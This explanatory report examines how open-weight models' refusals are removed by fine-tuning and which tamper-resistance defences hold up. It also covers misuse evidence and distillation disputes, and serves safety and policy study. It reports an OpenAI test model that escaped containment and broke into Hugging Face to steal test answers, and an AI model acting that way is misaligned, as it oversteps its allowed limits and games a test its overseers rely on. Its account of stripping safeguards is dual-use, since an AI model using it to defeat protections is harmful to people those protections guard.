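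An automatic judge scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score meant the model had complied with a specific and convincing answer. For each model and kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried many variations and kept the one the judge scored highest, provided the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Their averages across the seven kinds of deliberate tampering were nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would not have needed to find one particular weakness.

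No family of models stood out as hard to tamper with. Among the Qwen3 models, those with instruction and safety training held up slightly better than the base versions. After deliberate tampering, the trained model with 4 billion weights scored 0.76 on average and the base model 0.84 (lower is safer). Among the Llama 3 models, the base versions held up better, apparently because the trained versions wrote better answers once they complied. Mistral's 7-billion-weight instruction model scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had few refusals for tampering to remove.

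Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had tried to protect, but the defences helped little. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But even before tampering, the protected model got only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, left general ability intact and reduced the accidental damage from harmless training, but it made almost no difference against deliberate tampering, with a worst-case score of 0.87.

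Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack. The best result came from a defence called Booster, which, after they tuned it against that attack, reduced one Qwen model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. A defence like this might stop a low-effort attempt.

These scores do not show that a tampered model could help someone cause serious harm, because the judge gives high scores to convincing answers, which may still be wrong. The limit on lost ability partly guards against this. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B would comply with almost any request, but its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. The experiments also cover only refusals, so they provide no evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material.

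Most of the models were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In preliminary tests on two larger models, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored up to 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93. These experiments and those of Dombrowski and colleagues show no sign that size alone protects refusals, but neither set included a model with trillions of weights.

### One modified copy, many users

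Most people who want a model without refusals couldn't make one themselves, but once one person has uploaded a modified model, others can download it as easily as the original. That person can also run it behind a website, so that users only have to type their requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Many users of these models probably have harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction or doing security work that ordinary models refuse.

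A safeguard that stops 99% of users may protect very little if one of the other 1% publishes a copy of the model with the safeguard removed. Closed models have a similar problem, because people share prompts that get past their safeguards. But a provider that discovers such a prompt can try to block it for every user at once, while nobody can repair a modified model on thousands of private computers.

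Hardware still limits who can use the largest models. Kimi K3 would fill seven data-centre chips even after compression, so someone with only a laptop could not run a modified copy. Governments, companies and well-funded criminal groups can buy or rent the machines, and one of them could sell access to a modified copy to customers without the hardware. Such a service would be easier to trace than a private copy, because investigators can follow its machine rentals and customer payments.

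The hardware limit also weakens as distillation moves abilities into smaller models. For example, R1's 32-billion-weight student came close to its far larger teacher on competition mathematics, and a good laptop could run a compressed version. The risk depends heavily on whether dangerous abilities transfer to small models as well as mathematical ones do. Those that rely on knowledge may not, because knowledge seems harder to distil than reasoning.

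### Child abuse imagery

A harmful model may be available but unused, and people who try to use it may not cause the harm they intend. The evidence on child abuse imagery covers availability, use and harm. Most of it concerns image and video models, which are usually much smaller than the leading language models and can run on ordinary computers.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Offenders had often both avoided a model's safeguards and given it new abilities. IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for making abuse material, because they run privately and without moderation. Casper and colleagues likewise describe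 modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making it.

IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that IWF identified 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more images than in all of 2025. IWF said some of these showed children under two.

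These figures cover only what analysts found. The true total is probably higher, because offenders exchange a lot of material privately. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that the number of videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, and that many more open-source video models became available in 2025. The counts do not separate images made with open-weight models from the rest, so the evidence that such models dominate comes from offenders' discussions and the models they share.

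Victims are harmed even when no new physical abuse takes place. IWF reports that offenders used images of one survivor's childhood abuse to train models that others could download for free. She is now in her twenties, and the damage is lasting because the weights are public and anyone who keeps a copy can go on producing new images of her.

### Terrorism

There is good evidence that models that will help with terrorism are available, and some evidence that attackers use AI, but little evidence specific to open-weight models. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, described a pilot test that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused outright 57%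 of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered anyway.

Two of the 27 were modified versions of open-weight models that anyone could download, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Among models with their safeguards intact, the safest included both closed and open-weight models. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. An open-weight developer can evidently train a model to refuse well, but this protects only against people who use the model as released.

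The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism had listed. It allowed only one question per conversation, so a persistent user might have got more help. The pilot measured the models' answers, and nobody acted on them.

The organisation also records real cases. By July 2026 it had counted more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. But the count includes AI tools of any kind, and a link to a death does not show that the attack would have failed without the tool. We therefore cannot tell from the count how much modified open-weight models have contributed.

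### Cyberattacks

Attackers have used models from open-weight developers, but the best-described cases do not depend on the weights being public. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a 2026 campaign whose operator had set up several AI coding tools. These tools included DeepSeek and Qwen, which the operator accessed directly, and the American tools Claude Code and Codex. There is no evidence in the case that the operator used a modified copy of either Chinese model.

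*Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents, makes the broader claim that Chinese hackers more than doubled the volume of their attacks by using DeepSeek. However, the entry's summary is AI-generated from press coverage that also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT. It contains too little detail to show how much of the increase came from DeepSeek, let alone from its open weights.

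Kimi K3 shows that a model can attempt attacks without being very good at them. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in government tests. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports results on 41 tasks that used flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In safety-gap terms, its compliance was high and its accuracy was low. Accuracy could rise quickly with a better open-weight model.

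### Closed models also fail

Defenders of open models can fairly point out that closed ones have been involved in some of the most serious incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it believed to be the first large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. According to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*, the company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group was able to use the model even though Anthropic had kept its weights private.

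Keeping a model's weights private does not guarantee control over it, because containment can fail even without misuse. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its own models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing an unreleased model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, and that the model broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

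A closed provider can still act after a safeguard fails. Anthropic found the operation that used Claude Code, and a provider that detects such misuse can close accounts, warn victims and improve its filters for everyone. The Hugging Face incident also shows the value of a provider's records. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the model as its own. If the attacker had been running a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer would have had a record to check.

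That reply is right, but it depends on the provider noticing the misuse. A banned user can open another account, and the operator in Unit 42's case routed requests to Claude Code and Codex through a third party to make them harder to trace. Closed providers reduce misuse most when they actively look for it and share what they find.

Counting published incidents is a poor way to compare misuse of open-weight and closed models. Providers discover misuse of hosted models partly by searching their own logs. No one has comparable logs for private copies, so much of the misuse of open-weight models could go unseen. More known incidents with closed models would therefore not show that people misuse them more.

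Offenders' choices are better evidence of whether monitoring matters. IWF's analysts saw people on child abuse forums warn each other against cloud-based services because their activity could be traced, and some forums ban users who try these services. Monitoring deters these offenders, so having a private copy of a model is an advantage to them. The hackers who used Claude Code accepted the risk of detection, perhaps because they wanted the most capable tool. If so, open-weight models will become more attractive to such groups as the models' lag in cybersecurity shrinks.

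## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

Present evidence suggests that safeguards can be made to survive modification only partly. The most durable method so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. In one large test, models trained this way withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject. Defences that developers add to a finished model fail much sooner. Outside testers have defeated the best of them with only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples.

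### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They wanted the models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used test questions on related virology and laboratory techniques as a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

The filter had two stages. First, a simple word search looked for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this search. A small classifier then checked the rest, separating documents about the dangerous subject from those that only mentioned pathogens in passing. Because it checked so few documents, the classifier used only 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

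In practice the team preferred to remove too much. For the main part of pretraining they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier in one version of the final training phase, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but no better than chance on the stricter form of the biology test. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid another defence, circuit breaking. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on chosen topics but, like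 refusal training, probably leaves much of the knowledge in place.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

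It is unclear how much this failure matters. O'Brien and colleagues expect a model with a search tool to add little danger, because a person could use the same tool without the model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts find technical answers online more easily than other people, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks technical knowledge would still be less dangerous than one that has it, even with a search engine. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

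O'Brien and colleagues also trained the models on documents containing false biology, on the theory that false beliefs would be harder to undo than gaps in knowledge. This often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps because the documents still taught them its vocabulary.

These models were weak even for their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the standard test questions correctly, which is close to the 46% it would get by always choosing the longest answer. They used stricter versions of the test to rule out that shortcut, but the experiment still provides little evidence about filtering in a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

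### The weaker result for gpt-oss

The failed attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, a stronger model, is less encouraging. Casper and colleagues, who cite *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) for this result, conclude that filtering can work but that its success may depend on the details of how a developer does it. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to find it, so it is hard to learn which details matter.

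A more capable model may learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models need more extensive filtering. If they do, the results for small models overstate how well the same filtering would work on more capable ones.

Filtering is also less effective against general tendencies. Researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models sometimes became easier to trick into giving harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a small part of a model's training data. A model doesn't need such facts to be rude or to agree to a harmful request, so removing a small set of documents does little to prevent either.

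### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents discards useful text and misses isolated passages on the unwanted subject in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. A classifier marks the tokens about the unwanted subject, and training either skips them or replaces them with a blank marker.

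One study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering individual tokens from the training data removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents, with less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical examinations and showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

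Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the filtered model's skill at predicting medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. These figures do not measure how much computing power an attacker would need to add medical knowledge to the filtered model. That model has already learned English and a good deal of biology, so the attacker would not have to train one from scratch.

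Token filtering also made refusals easier to teach. After training on examples of refusing medical questions, models whose earlier training text had blanks in place of medical terms refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. Models trained on filtered documents were poor at telling the two apart and refused many ordinary requests too. Token filtering therefore suits a developer better than document filtering if the model should both lack certain knowledge and refuse questions about it.

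Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used the removed documents as negative examples. Their models trained normally on the filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the wrong direction on medical text. In simplified form, that step is

θ ← θ + cη∇L(θ),

where θ stands for the weights, L is the model's error on the medical text, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, η is the usual step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. Ordinary training has a minus sign here, which makes the error smaller.

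The table shows how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. RMU is an unlearning method, meant to remove knowledge from a finished model by steering its internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern.

| Protection | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
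| Document filtering, then RMU | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, suppression raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about 20-fold over document filtering alone. Its advantage grew with model size, whereas RMU added little at any size. Still, every model recovered, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining, or the length of about fifteen novels.

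That is also far less than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test, but the two studies measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predict medical papers, which a model can get better at just by learning their style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about the subject. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were also much smaller, so there was less knowledge to recover. Their comparison is good evidence about which methods work better, but not about how long any of them would protect a leading model.

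### Why cybersecurity is hard to filter

Even fairly distinct subjects, such as medicine and weapons-related biology, overlap with useful ones. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed medicine in their largest model, its error rose by 4.09 on medical questions. It also rose by 0.59 on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine, and by 0.16 on general questions.

The subject nearest to cybersecurity is programming, one of the main uses of language models. Someone repairing a security flaw needs to understand how an attacker could exploit it, so removing text about attacks would also make the model worse at defence. Removing only the most explicit material might achieve little, because a good programmer can work out many attacks from ordinary knowledge of how software behaves, and a capable model may be able to as well. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with the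 broader question of whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless training data.

An agent can also read the documentation and code of the program it is attacking. That puts much of the relevant information in its prompt, where filtering the training data has no effect.

To get around part of the problem, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models filter dual-use knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate library, which the model could consult only for trusted users. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because whoever runs it decides what goes into the prompt.

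### Training against a simulated attacker

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't be applied to the finished models many developers already have. In 2024 two research teams published methods for making the safeguards of such models harder to remove. Both teams reported large gains, but their methods are now mainly of historical interest.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats the following steps:

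1. The training program simulates a short fine-tuning attack on the model.
2. It measures how much of the forbidden ability came back.
3. It adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would have recovered less.
4. It also corrects for any damage to the model's ordinary abilities.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[L_attack(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_keep(θ).

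Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_attack is low when the attacked model still lacks the forbidden ability. L_keep is low when the model predicts harmless text well and processes it much as it did before TAR. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims.

The choice of L_attack mattered. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible, but the model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered quickly. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better, and eventually thwarted the simulated attacker at every step.

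They tested TAR on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, against up to 26 attacks. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would get 25%.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
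| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR kept the model close to guessing on the forbidden subject, while RMU lost nearly all its effect. But TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large drop for a developer competing on such scores. The full loss may be greater, since the general test left out subjects related to the forbidden one. For cybersecurity, the test probably missed much of the damage to legitimate computing knowledge.

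TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After tampering, about 64% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the same model with ordinary refusal training. Tamirisa and colleagues also acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against attacks unlike those used in its training.

### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to erase the internal information that a model uses to produce harmful text. Their method minimises

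L = L_keep + α × L_noise − β × L_harm.

L_keep is the model's error on harmless text, and L_harm is its error on harmful text. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting harmful text badly. L_noise measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random noise, and α and β are constants.

Most of the defence's protection came from the noise term. Rosati and colleagues attacked a Llama model with 7 billion weights and scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The strongest attacks raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to about 0.73. The defended model's score never rose above 0.13 with the noise term, but without it the model did no better than the undefended one. A model can evidently learn to give poor answers on a subject while retaining the information needed for good ones.

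The paper also sets out four conditions for a successful defence. The defence should make an attack take longer, leave the model's normal abilities intact, work against harmful data that the defender did not use, and still let people fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. A model that nobody could fine-tune would resist tampering very well, but it would fail the last condition, because the hospital in the earlier example could not adapt it to write notes.

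Rosati and colleagues claimed only that representation noising protects against harmful data similar to the examples they had used to build it. Even this limited protection was weak when Tamirisa and colleagues tested it against their own attacks, and 74.5% of harmful requests succeeded, slightly more than for a newer Llama model with only ordinary refusal training.

### What outside testers found

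The same problem soon appeared in TAR. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined several of these defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying too much on them in their current state. Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 study that found harmless fine-tuning could weaken refusals.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, this study and another found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and seriously damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. This was part of the reason they left TAR out of their comparison. Hossain and colleagues' later tests, described above, also found a large loss of general ability.

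Casper and colleagues surveyed this literature in March 2026. Designers of defences often report that their models resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences added after pretraining last for several hundred fine-tuning steps, and models with longer-lasting defences tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency. Ordinary unlearning and safety training fail within dozens of steps.

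The gap between designers' and outsiders' results can arise without carelessness, because designers have to choose which attacks to test and small changes to an attack can alter the outcome. An attacker needs only one attack that works. A new defence, including data filtering, therefore deserves little confidence until other people have tried to break it. O'Brien and colleagues say that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

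Most of this testing also covers only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this is too narrow, because people who run a model themselves can change its behaviour without training it.

### Gradient sealing

Newer work tries to block relearning more directly. Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a slight change in that weight would affect the error. If the gradients for a forbidden subject are close to zero, training on that subject barely changes the model.

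Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, show that, for one small training step,

gain in forbidden ability ≤ η × K × ‖g‖, approximately.

Here η is the step size, K limits how quickly the ability can change as the weights change, and ‖g‖ is the size of the attacker's gradient in the directions that affect the ability. Ordinary unlearning lowers the model's current score on a subject but does not necessarily make ‖g‖ small, so two models that give the same answers can relearn the subject at very different speeds.

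Li and colleagues' method uses the gates inside a language model. A gate passes a signal on when its input is positive. When the input is strongly negative, the gate passes almost nothing, and small changes to the weights feeding it have almost no effect, so the gradients of those weights are close to zero. They train a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject to find the gates that matter most. They then go back to the original weights and push those gates' inputs far below zero for that subject, while training the model to keep its normal abilities.

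In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues tried four older unlearning methods on facts about 20 authors that the model had never learned. With all four, the model could still learn many of those facts later. With RMU, a score for how much of the material the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257 after fine-tuning. They report that, in several model families, gradient sealing resisted such learning better than the older methods.

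Another of their experiments suggests how hard it is to block every way a model can learn. When they completely blocked learning in the 10% of each layer's channels that seemed most important, the model still learned about three-quarters as much as before. The inequality above also covers only a single step, while an attacker can take thousands. Gradient sealing may well be better than TAR, but TAR also did well in its designers' tests.

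### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer can also transfer everything except the suppressed knowledge to a new model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to a teacher model, then trained a randomly initialised student to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

The unlearned teacher may still contain the unwanted knowledge, but its outputs no longer show it. A student trained only on those outputs reproduces the teacher's behaviour without acquiring the hidden information that lets the teacher recover the knowledge. The student must start from random weights, because a copy of the teacher would already contain that information. A random start should also guard against subliminal learning, which seems to require that teacher and student start from the same weights.

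Lee and colleagues tested this on knowledge of Korean and on multiplication and division. Teacher models that had unlearned these abilities regained them quickly under fine-tuning. Student models distilled from them gave the same kinds of answers but relearned the abilities much more slowly.

The main drawback of distillation after unlearning is the computing power it requires. A student with random weights has to learn language, facts and reasoning from scratch, which takes close to another pretraining run, on top of running the teacher. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, filtering the data beforehand would have added less than 1% to the computation. Distillation after unlearning therefore makes most sense for a developer that already planned to distil a smaller model, since only the unlearning is extra.

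O'Brien and colleagues also note that these experiments tested only small models, with at most 500 million weights, and attacks of at most 500 steps. Success also depends on how thoroughly the teacher hides the unwanted knowledge. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a safeguarded model's answers can still help another model gain harmful abilities, which suggests that some of this knowledge may reach the student.

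### What would count as success?

Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a defence can succeed only against attackers with limited resources. Tamirisa and colleagues did not consider attackers who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues count a defence as successful if an attack takes more training than the attacker can carry out. Li and colleagues add that an attack succeeds only if the model is still useful afterwards, because an attacker gains little from a model that has regained one ability and lost the rest.

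Researchers usually measure resistance in steps or tokens, which are easy to count but are a poor guide to what an attacker can afford. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning already has the skill and equipment to run a few thousand more, at very little extra cost. Their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. Casper and colleagues suggest that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

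Good training data may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues took their attack data from a public research collection that, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. They estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to collect than their harmless stand-in. This matters most for a filtered model, which has to learn the subject from the new data. Nobody has established how good the data must be, so their estimate is rough.

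The value of a safeguard then depends on who is trying to remove it. The table gives a rough judgement, based on the evidence above, for a model small enough to fine-tune on rented chips.

| Attacker | Safeguards added after pretraining | Filtered pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Can only download and run models | Hold until someone publishes a modified copy | Hold until someone publishes a copy with the knowledge restored |
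| Can fine-tune, but has no specialist data | Probably fail | May hold, unless public text is good enough |
| Has experts and a budget for data | Fail | Delay the attacker and add to the cost |
| Can pretrain a comparable model | Make little difference | Make little difference |

Filtering seems most useful against people who have some technical skill but know little about the dangerous subject. This group is large, and developers worry about it because its members stand to gain the most from a model's help.

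The cost of hardware adds some protection for the largest open-weight models, so Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups. These groups are also the most able to pay for data.

Removing safeguards is likely to require less skill over time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, points out that an attacker can use one AI model for the engineering needed to remove another's safeguards. Models already complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a defence that relies on attackers being poor programmers may not last long. A defence that attackers need scarce data or laboratory experience to overcome should last longer, at least for biology. In cybersecurity, attackers may need neither, because much of the relevant material is public code.

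## Can a company stop others from distilling its closed model?

A company that keeps its weights private does not have to worry about modified copies, but competitors can still train their own models on its model's answers. The company can make this slower and more expensive, though no company that sells wide access to its best models has yet shown that it can stop the practice. Anthropic and OpenAI banned thousands of accounts in 2026 and made their models' reasoning harder to obtain, yet Anthropic's counts of suspected distillation rose sharply that year. It is harder to tell how much the accused companies gained, because most of the evidence is in their accusers' private logs.

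### The accusations from February to June 2026

Three American companies, including Google and OpenAI, complained of distillation in February 2026. Google said one campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests, and OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to copy American models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

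Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February it reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic saw huge numbers of similar requests aimed at a few abilities, such as coding and the use of software tools. It used internet addresses and data attached to the requests to infer who had sent them. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, the accounts it had linked to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies that had seen the same activity supported some of the attributions. Anthropic did not publish the logs, and it did not show that any of the three companies had trained a released model on Claude's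 answers.

In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), based on reporting by Reuters, puts the alleged campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, but the article does not explain how Anthropic identified them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

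### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that he also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. He did not reveal what the information about distillation was, and Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that he presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3.

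A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusation political or reckless. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge the following week but also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by the American research centre CSET. The German broadcaster DW quotes the ministry as saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

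Xian's point about timing is good but not conclusive. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes longer than two weeks, but fine-tuning comes late in training and takes much less time. Fable had also been available before July. According to AsiaOne, Anthropic disabled it worldwide after the US Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June, so Moonshot could have collected some answers more than a month before it released Kimi K3. Even so, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

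The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and states that Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. But some of its details are wrong or odd. It claims that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek published R1. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which might explain why GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are listed, but not the dates given for the distillation. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI published that model under a licence that lets anyone build on it.

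Anthropic's own report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, gives little support to the claim about Fable. Its Moonshot case mainly concerns Claude Opus, an older line of models. The only distillation attempt it describes that involved Fable or the related Mythos models was by Zhipu. Anthropic published only selected cases, so the report does not rule out that Moonshot copied Fable. But if Anthropic had seen Moonshot doing so on a large scale, this report would have been an obvious place to say so.

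### The September counts

Anthropic's report of 10 September accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude since February. The table compares its counts with those from February.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
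| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given | |

The totals cover different periods, so they don't reliably show which company was most active at any one time. Still, DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

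These counts also cover many uses of Claude besides generating answers for a student model to imitate. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of answers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot's customers received Claude's replies while believing they were using Kimi. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, some containing confidential code and working passwords.

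Anthropic attributes these campaigns to the companies with high confidence, again without publishing the logs. In some cases it may have seen closely how the answers were used, since SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Anthropic says the answers Alibaba collected helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 but does not explain how it knows.

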